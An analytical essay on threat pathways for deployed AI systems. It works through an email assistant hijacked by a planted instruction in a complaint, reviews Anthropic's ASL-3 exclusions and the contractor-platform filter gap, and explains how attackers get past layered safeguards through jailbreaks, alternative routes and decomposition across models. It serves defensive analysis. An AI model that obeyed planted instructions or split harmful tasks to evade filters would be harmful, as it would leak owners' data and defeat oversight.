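# Which threat pathways AI deployment safety measures cover, and how overlooked pathways are found

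## Threat models, pathways and the parts of a deployed AI system

A threat model describes who might cause harm through a system, what they want, what access and skill they have, and which pathways they could use. Security engineers have written threat models for ordinary software for decades. AI developers need them too, because every safety test and control depends on assumptions about where harm will come from, even if nobody has written them down. A team that tests a chatbot by typing hostile requests into it has assumed that the danger comes from the user. That is a reasonable first guess for a bare chatbot, but if the system also reads email from strangers, the assumption leaves out anyone who might attack it through an email.

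The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "model" for the program that turns inputs into outputs, and "system" for one or more models plus the other components that make them usable, such as a chat interface. Most people interact only with systems, and much of what can go wrong depends on the components around the model.

### What surrounds the model

In a hypothetical but fairly ordinary deployment, a company that sells and repairs heaters gives its support staff an email assistant. The assistant reads the support inbox, searches the company's files, sends mail, and calls a scheduling plug-in that another firm runs. Before launch, the company fine-tuned the underlying model, which means it trained an existing model further, using several years of old support tickets so that the replies would suit its business.

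When a staff member types a request, the model receives much more than the request, including a system prompt. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines this as application-specific instructions from the model's developer or the application's designer, which typically precede all other input. The heater company's system prompt might contain a refund limit and a rule against explaining how to disable a safety cut-out.

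Retrieved documents give the model information that postdates its training, such as this morning's email. The system searches the inbox and the file store for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Memory works similarly, but the material is notes that the system itself saved in earlier sessions. Filters are separate programs, often models themselves, that classify what goes into and comes out of the model and block whatever looks harmful.

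Tools let an AI system take actions as well as produce text. Rescorla (2026) describes how this works in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. Ordinary software called the agent wrapper sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools, with a description of each. If the model outputs a specially structured request for a tool, the wrapper runs the tool and passes the result back to the model without notifying the user. This repeats until the model produces a normal reply. A system that takes actions through tools in this way over several steps is called an agent.

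Rescorla points out that adding a tool doesn't require adapting the model, because each tool comes with its own description. This is convenient, but it means the heater company can connect the scheduling plug-in and change what its assistant can do, and what outsiders can do with it, without changing the model it tested in the spring.

All this text reaches the model as one stream. Language models have no separate channels for data and instructions, as Vassilev and colleagues note, so a model can treat a sentence in a retrieved email as an order from the owner. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to treat prompt assembly as a separate security boundary. According to Microsoft, many teams find that AI systems fail more often in the gaps between components than at the obvious boundaries. Microsoft gives no figures, but one would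 expect this when a prompt combines text from five or six sources.

One way to see how many parts there are is to look at what a careful operator would log. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a non-profit software-security project, recommends records of:

- tool calls, with their arguments and the identity behind them
- writes to memory, with their source
- every document that somebody adds to the searchable store, changes or deletes
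- the passages that went in front of the model for each request
- the versions of the model and the prompt

Such logs are meant to let investigators trace damage to its origin, so each entry records a place where damage might start.

A deployed AI system also depends on software and the people who build and run it. *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter from No Starch Press, diagrams a model's route from experiment to production. Both stages use outside software libraries. Engineers train the model in the experiment environment, and an administrator logs in to the production environment to manage access keys and install new versions. Vassilev and colleagues add dependencies that ordinary software lacks, including the collection of training data, models that somebody else built, and third-party plug-ins. The heater company has all three, since it trained on old tickets, started from an existing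 base model, and connected the model to a scheduler.

Rescorla lists the parties around such a system: the model provider, the sources of training data, the model's customers, the external data that users supply, and the outside systems that it contacts. These parties have no particular reason to trust one another, and misbehaviour by any one of them can make the whole system misbehave. The list should also include the company's own engineers and administrators, who can rewrite the system prompt or switch off a filter without attacking anything.

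### Pathways, and three things that are not pathways

A threat pathway is the whole sequence of steps from an entry point to a harm. The entry point is where the pathway first reaches the system, such as a user's prompt, a web page the model reads or a training document. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from a deployed system, such as refusal training, a filter, monitoring or an access limit. Coverage describes which of the existing pathways a test has tried or a safeguard was designed to block. It is hard to measure mainly because nobody has a list of the pathways that exist.

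Official definitions differ a little. Rescorla's threat model describes the attackers, their capabilities and their objective, but not the routes they take. NIST's glossary defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models aspects of the attack and defence sides of, for example, an application or a system. The nearest standard term to a pathway is NIST's *threat scenario*, a set of discrete threat events, associated with one or more sources and "partially ordered in time". Partial ordering is sensible because an outsider has to send an email before the assistant can read it, but it makes no difference whether the company connected its plug-in before or after the outsider began planning.

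A threat model should also cover people who mean no harm, such as an employee in a hurry. Microsoft includes accidents, in which people overestimate the system, use its output in settings it doesn't suit, or accept errors they had no easy way to spot.

Now suppose that a competitor wants the heater company's wholesale prices. The competitor sends the support inbox an ordinary-looking complaint that contains one sentence addressed to the assistant. A staff member asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The system searches the files as the planted sentence directs, finds the price list, and mails it to the competitor. All of that, from the arrival of the complaint to the loss of the prices, is one pathway. Security writing has several other words that people use loosely for the same thing:

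- A **vulnerability** is a weakness. In this case, the model cannot reliably tell the company's instructions from text that a stranger wrote.
- A **technique** is a way to use a weakness. In this case, the competitor writes an instruction to the assistant into an email.
- A **hazard** is a dangerous state. In this case, the assistant has the confidential price list in its working text and can send mail to any address with nobody checking. No harm has happened yet, and it need not take an attacker to cause one: a mistyped address would do.

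These differences matter when deciding what to fix. The company could remove the hazard by having a person approve every outgoing attachment, but the vulnerability would remain. A list of vulnerabilities will probably miss the administrator who is authorized to log in. A catalogue of techniques is useful for ideas (the best known for AI is MITRE ATLAS, which collects tactics, techniques and case studies), but a team could try every suitable technique in it through the chat window without ever testing the inbox.

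The term "hazard" is used especially inconsistently. Bengio and colleagues define it as an event or activity that could cause harm. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, use it for a potential source or category of harm, such as violent crime or self-harm. A third sense, from safety engineering, is a dangerous state. This sense has the advantage of distinguishing the state from both the attack that exploits it and the damage that follows.

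### Terms for attacks and for checks

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to give help its developers trained or configured it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many requests. Indirect prompt injection is when an outsider places instructions in content that a model reads while working for someone else. The competitor's complaint is an example.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, separates them by objective, with injection hijacking the system's task and jailbreaking getting past safety limits to produce forbidden content. The survey adds that the two often compound in practice. Separating them by who supplied the text is more useful for tracing pathways. A jailbreak comes from the user, whereas the person behind an indirect injection may have no account on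 the system.

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker could do this by slipping doctored tickets into the heater company's archive before the fine-tuning.

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers typically write it, according to Bengio and colleagues, and they or a regulator can use it to make decisions such as whether to deploy. Red teaming can supply some of the evidence, but whoever writes the safety case has to explain why that evidence is enough.

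### Fifteen cells for one assistant

Any entry point can in principle lead to any harm, so the two can be set out as the rows and columns of a table. Maple and colleagues similarly treat attacks and hazards as separate dimensions of jailbreaks, which lets testers pair any attack mechanism with any category of harm.

For the email assistant, combining five entry points with three harms gives fifteen cells. Each cell below shows one of many possible pathways. The users are the company's staff, so emails from customers count as third-party content.

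| Entry point | Data leak | Unauthorised action | Dangerous advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompt | An employee extracts salary files that are off limits to them | An employee has the assistant send mail in a manager's name | An employee obtains instructions for bypassing a safety cut-out |
| Third-party content | A line in a complaint causes the assistant to mail out the price list | A line in a shared document causes it to cancel a repair | A false repair guide in the files ends up in replies to customers |
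| Tool | The scheduling plug-in keeps copies of customer details | The plug-in's output contains an instruction to send mail | The plug-in returns a note that a recalled heater is safe |
| Training data | The assistant repeats a home address from an old ticket | Doctored tickets trained it to approve refunds whenever a certain phrase appears | Old tickets contain repair advice that engineers have since withdrawn |
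| Software or operator | A tampered library copies the inbox to an outsider | An administrator turns off approvals, and drafts go out unread | An engineer deletes the cut-out rule from the system prompt |

Suppose the company hires testers who spend a month typing requests into the assistant, trying to produce all three harms. They will have filled the top row, which is three of the fifteen cells, and the company will have no results for the other twelve. Ten thousand more prompts would make the results in the top row more reliable but would not fill any other cells.

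Three is a high estimate. The benchmark from Maple and colleagues is serious work, with 264 starting prompts across eleven categories of harm. Testers sent the prompts to eight models, both unchanged and rewritten with known jailbreak methods. The stated threat model is an adversary who submits one text prompt and sees one response, and Maple and colleagues say that tool-using systems and data poisoning are out of scope. If the heater company ran this benchmark on its assistant, it would get a result for the dangerous-advice cell in the top row and perhaps a hint about data leaks from the privacy prompts, but it would learn nothing about whether the assistant sends mail that it shouldn't.

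Some pathways cross several rows. The theft of the price list involves an email, the file search and the outgoing mail, but it belongs under third-party content because it first reached the system there. Maple and colleagues use a comparable rule, placing each attack in one category according to its dominant mechanism. Without a rule like this, two teams could run identical tests and report different coverage.

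The count is a crude measure, because a filled cell means only that somebody tried at least one pathway in it, and the cells are not equally likely or equally harmful. A grid does make gaps visible, though. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorted 116 research papers into a similar grid, with layers of the system on one side and the timing of attacks on the other. One block of cells held only 9 entries, 6.3% of the total, although the survey rates the threats in that block as the highest-impact class. These figures count papers, so they measure researchers' attention and are little help in predicting what attackers will target.

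A grid can also only show gaps within the categories it includes. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker must control (queries, outside resources, training data or the model itself). Those four kinds of control match the rows above fairly well, apart from the broader software and operator row. But one of their goals, availability, has no column here. An attacker with this goal wants to stop other people from using the system. For example, none of the fifteen cells covers an email that ties up the assistant all day so that no customer gets an answer. If the grid had a column for availability, the same month of testing would cover three of twenty cells.

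## What published safety measures say they cover and exclude

A safeguard usually covers only the threats its developer planned for, so it helps to check what the developer says its safeguards are not meant to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several such statements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) describes which dangerous capabilities call for stronger protections, and until 2026 it organised those protections into AI Safety Levels. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released under the third level, ASL-3.

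### What ASL-3 is for

ASL-3 includes a deployment standard, which covers people who misuse a model through ordinary access. It also includes a security standard, which covers theft of the model's weights (its numerical parameters), because a thief could run the model without safeguards. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed it.

Anthropic's deployment measures target extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons that adds to what someone could do without a language model. They also target universal jailbreaks, which would let a user extract long chains of such help. Anthropic says the measures do not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN weapons, defend against jailbreaks that aren't universal, or stop people extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

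Suppose the heater company had built its email assistant on Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 would make it harder for a staff member to get help with a pathogen, but it isn't aimed at any of the fifteen cells in the company's table. Anthropic's other measures, including refusal training and a usage policy, may help with some of them. Still, the company can't tell from a model's ASL-3 status whether a stranger could use an email to get at its price list.

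The main new safeguard, classifier guards, covered fewer kinds of weapon than the standard. These guards are filters built from language models, and they initially focused only on biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). For the other three kinds of weapon, the model still had only the older protections, such as its training to refuse.

How strict the standard is also depends on how it is interpreted. The RSP required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model and to make a compelling case that it had sufficiently mapped out the threats and the ways an adversary could carry them out. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic interprets this as identifying the most salient and likely paths to CBRN harm and putting significant obstacles in them. It rejects stricter readings, such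 as guarding against every path or completely blocking the chosen ones, because the burden would be out of proportion to the benefits.

That seems a reasonable way to set priorities, but the claim to have met the standard then depends on a judgement about which paths are likely. Anthropic acknowledges that solid real-world statistics for such judgements don't exist.

The evidence for the safeguards is strongest on the threat pathway that Anthropic chose. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a public challenge, red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question. Four of them got answers to all eight, which took each an estimated 33 hours or more. The challenge used earlier, larger classifiers than the ones Anthropic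 deployed, so the deployed ones may be weaker.

Four successes are few if an attacker needs many answers to build a weapon, but if one good answer is enough, the relevant number is closer to 339. The challenge couldn't test how many answers an attacker needs.

### Insiders outside the security standard

Anthropic's security standard is meant to stop hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, "basic insiders" and state-sponsored attackers who use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and insiders who are "sophisticated" or compromised by a state.

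The distinction here between basic and sophisticated insiders depends on access, not skill. A basic insider has no persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request temporary access, so a junior engineer who can make such a request counts as sophisticated.

Anthropic added this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, and described it in its log of policy changes as a minor revision to a footnote (Anthropic, 2026). The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. They also pointed out that outsiders couldn't judge how minor the change was, because Anthropic hadn't said what share of its employees could get this access or which systems counted.

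A later dispute concerned people who work for Anthropic's cloud providers rather than for Anthropic. Anthropic keeps its model weights on the providers' computers, and the post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the weights can be no more secure than the providers are. According to the post, Anthropic's commitment to resist corporate espionage teams includes teams at those providers, which it probably can't resist.

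A member of Anthropic's staff replied that partner employees with physical access to the machines, but no authorised access to the weights, were in scope. His impression was that the company was highly protected against them. The critic still had a narrower worry, that Anthropic was counting people at other companies, with interests of their own, as sophisticated insiders. He first estimated that there were hundreds of these people, then allowed that there might be only tens. The public exchange didn't settle who was right.

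Insiders excluded from Anthropic's standard still face some controls. The company requires a second person to approve access to weights, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, and requires partners to have protections against insider threats. But it doesn't claim these controls would stop a sophisticated insider, so meeting the standard isn't evidence that they would.

### The premise that weapons take dozens of queries

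Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes keeping at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach the policy's chemical and biological weapons thresholds. The policy also requires regular risk reports that cover all of Anthropic's models.

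Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses four threats: sabotage by AI models, automated research and development, known chemical or biological weapons, and novel chemical or biological weapons. Its argument about known weapons depends on the premise that a non-expert would need substantial and persistent guidance, with dozens of queries over weeks if not months, because creating a biological weapon is complex and takes months.

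Anthropic gives priority to "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which work on nearly every relevant question and leave the model's answers accurate and detailed, because it assumes an attacker needs dozens of good answers. A jailbreak that works briefly, or that makes the model less competent, is less concerning because it would probably fail partway through the attacker's project.

Anthropic developed these views with outside experts, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Anthropic doesn't report an experiment that tests the premise directly, but in one relevant trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The company reports that those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Every plan still contained critical failures.

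This trial can support either side. Two days of access made the plans considerably better, which suggests that even short access has some value. But none of the plans was good enough, as expected if an attacker needs to keep coming back with questions. The trial also measured planning, and a novice might still fail in the laboratory with a plan that had no critical failures.

Anthropic concedes that somebody might construct a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out without further help. It says its safeguards would still reduce the risk in that case, though it would be less confident in them. The classifiers try to block all uses of concern, including brief ones, and many jailbreaks seem to make the model's answers worse. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic stated that its analysis had "provisionally excluded" threats that don't involve sustained interaction.

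Anthropic also assumes, less prominently, that attackers want the kinds of help its refusal rules cover. It describes those rules as quite broad, but an attacker who took an approach the rules didn't anticipate could get help without a jailbreak.

### Eight ways to get the help

The February report goes on to list other ways an attacker might get persistent guidance. Counting the main scenario as the first, there are eight variants:

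| Variant | How the attacker gets help | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses a highly effective universal jailbreak that is publicly known | Most salient and likely, but such jailbreaks are rare |
| 2 | Finds a private universal jailbreak alone | Plausible, but extensive red teaming finds few |
| 3 | Gets a private jailbreak from someone else, such as a black-market seller | Unlikely, since several things would have to go right |
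| 4 | Exploits an exemption for trusted users | Unlikely, though not implausible |
| 5 | Steals the model's weights | Very challenging for most attackers |
| 6 | Uses a copy that another thief has made widely available | Unlikely |
| 7 | Redacted | Redacted |
| 8 | Asks questions that seem benign but add up to useful help | Unlikely, given how the classifiers work |

Variants 1 to 3 differ mainly in where the jailbreak comes from, so the same classifiers address all three. Variants 4 to 6 bypass the classifiers altogether, so defending against them depends on vetting and security. This list is much better than one that covers only jailbreaks, but outsiders can't tell whether the redacted variant is a small addition to it or a serious gap in the defences. Anthropic redacts such material for public safety, and there may be no way to explain the variant without helping someone use it.

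The report gives some numbers for variant 4, which makes it easier to examine. Anthropic allows one life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and a few hundred other users have exemptions. It also offers a version without required classifiers to US government users with Secret or Top Secret clearance, and sets no fixed limit on their number. Anthropic vets these arrangements manually and expects to grant more exemptions over time.

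Protection also varies between models. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had ASL-3 protections, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and several older models had only ASL-2. Anthropic argues that the less capable models would add little risk even if attackers had full access to them. The safety argument for those models therefore depends on the capability tests being right, because their safeguards would offer much less protection if the tests were wrong.

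The biggest exclusion concerns novel weapons. Anthropic thinks these could do far more damage than known ones, but it hadn't extended its classifiers to all the relevant uses. Blocking all of these uses could hold back beneficial life sciences research, and the company wasn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would be worth the lost research. It rated the risk as low, with substantial uncertainty, because it judged that its models weren't yet capable enough.

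### What changed later in 2026

The August 2026 report corrected the February one by disclosing that the blocking classifiers had not been running on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and about 50,000 people had access. A review of the conversations found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't considered these platforms "as a risk surface" in its February report, and raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

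In variant 4, the life sciences company's exemptions covered up to 10,000 people, whom Anthropic had chosen to trust. About five times as many people had unfiltered access through a route missing from the published list. The threat model included the right harm and the right kind of attacker but omitted this entry point.

In February, Anthropic was highly uncertain whether its models could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known weapons. By August, according to a news story on Webull, it was acting as though its models could significantly assist relevant threat actors. As models get more capable, the argument for low risk has to rely more on safeguards, which makes gaps in those safeguards more serious.

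Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel weapons in a policy revision that took effect in May. The Next Web reports that the threshold changed from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models might already provide significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. It describes the revision as a way to track the threat model better. A later version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

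The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. He also finds it odd that cyber attacks aren't among the core threat models. Anthropic does address them in other documents. Its proposed framework for rating jailbreaks gives dangerous cybersecurity tasks as an example of what Anthropic wants to block, and its September threat intelligence report covers seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic may therefore be working on a harm that its risk report leaves out, but the report offers no overall assessment of that risk.

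### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw the lines

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework work much like Anthropic's policy. Each covers a few severe harms, sets capability thresholds for them, and requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. The comparison below uses OpenAI's April 2025 version and Google DeepMind's September 2025 version.

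| | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Novices and small groups, better-resourced weapons programmes, the model itself | Novices and experts, cyber attackers, the model itself | Actors with low to medium resources, cyber attackers, the model itself |
| Entry points | User access, trusted exemptions, stolen weights, internal use | User access, stolen weights, internal use | User access, stolen weights, internal use |
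| Harms | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research |
| Outside the main categories | Cyber attacks, manipulation | Manipulation; nuclear and radiological weapons, which it only researches | Harms below a severe scale |

The frameworks all cover biological weapons and the dangers of AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also track cyber attacks, but Anthropic's risk report leaves them out. Only Google DeepMind includes manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in 2025 and said it would handle persuasion through other policies. The companies sell broadly similar products to similar customers, so these differences probably reflect different judgements about which harms are severe enough to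 include.

None of the three frameworks has a category for indirect prompt injection. This makes some sense, because the categories describe harms and injection is a way into a system. But the frameworks' safeguards against misuse are mostly designed for cases where the user is the one who wants the harm. If an outsider hijacked an agent to carry out a cyber attack, the harm would be on OpenAI's list, but vetting users or banning their accounts would target the user instead of the outsider.

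### What the EU Code of Practice requires

In the European Union, companies don't decide entirely on their own which threats to cover. Developers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk.

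Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a process to identify other risks, considering broader categories such as public health and fundamental rights, as well as information about the model and past incidents. For each risk they identify, they must develop scenarios for how it could occur. Signatories can decide how many scenarios to develop and how detailed to make them, as long as the number and level of detail are appropriate.

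Signatories must state which threat actors their security measures are meant to stop, and these must include insiders. A developer might still be able to distinguish between basic and sophisticated insiders, as Anthropic does, but it would have to defend that distinction to a regulator as well as to its critics.

The four mandatory risks cover both subjects on which the company frameworks disagree. Anthropic says its risk report isn't designed to meet every regulatory requirement and that it will use separate documents where the law requires more. Readers therefore can't rely on the risk report alone to learn everything the company has assessed.

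The requirement for scenarios is probably more useful than the list of harms. A developer could assess CBRN risk thoroughly and still consider only users who type requests. If the developer has to describe how the harm would happen, it must at least choose an entry point, and a reviewer can then ask about others, though both might still overlook the contractors.

### Is a narrow scope a mistake?

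There is a good case for narrow safeguards, because classifiers are easier to train when the developer can specify exactly what to block, and each added subject causes more false alarms. A filter that treated all advanced biology as suspect would inconvenience thousands of researchers for each attacker it stopped. Concentrating on universal jailbreaks also seems to have produced progress. Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreaks that worked against its ASL-3 classifiers between May 2025 and February 2026.

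Developers tend not to measure what they exclude from their safeguards. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) raised a similar objection to draft US government guidance on misuse, which left out bias, discrimination and hallucination. It argued that these could play a role in misuse and that omitting them would foster a narrow view of the risk. The argument is stronger for excluded pathways than for excluded harms. If nobody tests how much an attacker can do with three good answers, the developer will have no evidence that could lead it to reconsider the exclusion.

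A threat model can also leave out some of the ways a harm could develop. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate AI research before fully automating it. Anthropic had explained why its model was far from replacing researchers, but a model might be dangerous without replacing them.

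thezvi raises a further problem with lists of pathways. Anthropic's report names eight routes by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely or manageable. He thinks the list is useful but can't support the conclusion that the overall risk is low, because the company designed its defences with those eight routes in mind. Success against them is a poor guide to how it would do against a ninth.

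On balance, the narrow scope of ASL-3 is defensible as a decision about where to put the strongest protections, but it is a much weaker reason not to collect evidence about the pathways it excludes. Testing a pathway takes far fewer resources than blocking it, and a false alarm in a test doesn't inconvenience customers. Anthropic could, for example, measure how much a novice gains from a single session with a jailbroken model and publish the result alongside the premise that such sessions don't matter much.

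Writing an exclusion down lets outsiders challenge it. Critics could argue about the insider footnote within days because Anthropic had published it, along with its definitions. Nobody outside the company could have objected to the omission of the feedback platforms, because no document mentioned them.

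## Why blocking one pathway does not show that a harm is prevented

Suppose a developer builds filters against hostile prompts, then hires a red team that gets almost nothing dangerous out of the model. To conclude from this that the model can no longer contribute to the harm, the developer must make the single-route assumption, often unstated, that harm will come by the one pathway that somebody tested or guarded.

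Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe a version of this inference: if the developer's own people can't cause harm with a model, an outsider won't be able to either. They call the argument naive and say it needs supplementing, for instance because an attacker may put in much more effort than the testers did. But an attacker can also do something different from what the testers did. To get from "this pathway is blocked" to "this harm is prevented", a developer needs four premises:

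- attackers will use the pathway that the developer tested
- no other pathway is as cheap for them
- the system that the developer tested is the one people use
- if there are several layers of safeguards, they fail independently

All four could be true, but a good red-teaming result doesn't establish any of them.

### Attackers who can choose

Say that outsiders want the heater company's price list and have two ways to get it. They can log in with a stolen staff password and type requests, which works 10% of the time, or they can email the assistant a planted instruction, which works 30% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) The company works hard on typed requests and cuts their success rate from 10% to 1%. How much safer the price list is depends on what the attackers do:

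| How attackers behave | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| All of them pick the better pathway | 30% | 30% |
| All of them try both, with independent results | 37% | 30.7% |
| Half use each pathway | 20% | 15.5% |
| 90% know only about typed requests, and the rest use email | 12% | 3.9% |

The company's test report would show the same tenfold improvement on typed requests in all four cases, but the actual benefit ranges from nothing to a reduction of about two thirds. If the company had instead cut the success rate of the email pathway to 1%, the success rate of attackers who pick the better pathway would have fallen from 30% to 10%.

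The last row is the most favourable to the company, but it may not stay true. Attackers who keep failing have a reason to look for another pathway, and anyone who finds one can tell the others.

Success rates also leave out cost. Suppose each attempt costs an attacker $100 by typed request and $600 by email, because a convincing complaint takes work. At the original success rates, stealing a price list costs $1,000 on average by typed request and $2,000 by email, so a sensible attacker uses typed requests. After the company's improvement, a success by typed request costs $10,000 on average, so the attacker switches to email and pays $2,000. The improvement made typed requests ten times as expensive but only doubled the cost of stealing a price list, because the attacker can switch to the next cheapest pathway.

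### The system people actually use

Red-teaming results apply to a particular model with particular safeguards switched on. Anthropic's classifiers did well in tests, but the ones that block content weren't running on its contractors' feedback platforms. Smaller differences between the tested and deployed systems are more common. A developer may test one version of a filter and deploy another, or, like the heater company, connect a new plug-in after testing.

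A developer can allow for such differences if it states them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical developer, which includes the claim that the tested safeguards are a conservative proxy for the deployed ones. This developer patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours in deployment. On the same schedule in the test, a tester who found a universal jailbreak could get answers to the whole list of harmful requests before the next patch, although a real attacker would supposedly have no use for so many answers at once. The developer therefore also patches during the test after every three requests the red team gets answered.

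That is fair only if experts are right that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. If they are wrong, the test makes the safeguards look better than they are. Apart from account bans, which it tests separately, the hypothetical developer had to explain only this difference in safeguards. A real deployment would probably have more differences to explain.

### Layers that share a weakness

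Developers usually combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, an approach called defence in depth. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, the share that gets through all three is 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001) only if the layers' misses are independent.

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get through. If a shared weakness defeats all three layers in 5% of attacks, and they fail independently in the other 95%, the share that gets through is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, roughly fifty times as much. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would only reduce this to 5.01%. Keeping three layers but reducing the shared weakness from 5% of attacks to 1% would bring the total down to 1.1%.

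Testing the layers one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. Each layer alone would miss 14.5% of attacks, counting those that exploit the shared weakness. A developer who measured these miss rates accurately and multiplied them would predict that 0.3% of attacks get through, but the real figure is about seventeen times higher. To find it, the developer would have to run the same attacks against all the layers together, including attacks that exploit the weakness. That is difficult for people who don't know the weakness exists. Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots.

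A model trained to refuse harmful requests, an input filter and an output filter all typically assess one conversation at a time. All three can therefore fail when no single conversation looks harmful.

### Harm assembled from permitted requests

People can use a model for something harmful without making a harmful request. For example, some people have used language models to apply for jobs under false identities. They asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as thousands of honest applicants do. Researchers call it a decomposition attack when somebody splits a harmful task into parts that each look innocent.

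An attacker can split a harmful task between different models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker with access to a frontier model, which is very capable but refuses harmful requests, and a weaker open model, which refuses much less. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful part. The attacker gives the difficult part to the frontier model and the harmful part to the weaker one.

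In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used 300 tasks that each called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, and Llama 2 70B, an open model, succeeded about 3% of the time at best. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. Splitting the task did not by itself explain the higher rate, because Llama 2 still succeeded only 3% of the time when it did both parts.

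Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus, while the larger Mixtral went from 25% to 31%. In a second experiment, with 130 hacking tasks, the best pair succeeded 22% of the time and the best single model 11%.

These models are now old and a language model wrote the tasks, so the exact rates aren't a good guide to what a real attacker could do. Opus's own score is more instructive, because a developer testing Opus alone would have correctly recorded no successful misuse in the first experiment, even though the attacker could use it without a jailbreak to do the part of the work that the weaker model couldn't.

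To know how much its release adds to the risk, the frontier developer has to consider what attackers can do with its model together with everything else they have. This is true even if the harmful step took place on somebody else's model, though the developer might reasonably argue that this makes it less responsible for the harm.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, argue that standard safety tests measure this poorly. Some tests use questions that a weak model can answer unaided, so they can't show what the strong model adds. Others use questions that safety-trained models don't refuse, so they can't show whether safeguards work. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that strong models could answer, safety-trained models refused and weak models got wrong. Only 50 biology questions met all three criteria,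 along with some on cybersecurity.

On the biology questions, GPT-5 gave the correct answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly. The best of four jailbreak methods raised this to 19%. When a weak model split each question into innocent-looking parts and assembled GPT-5's replies, the attacker got 45% right, or 51% after extra training for the weak model. The questions were multiple choice, so blind guessing would also have beaten 1.3%. The attacker's real benefit is therefore smaller than the increase from 1.3%, though this doesn't affect the comparison with jailbreaks.

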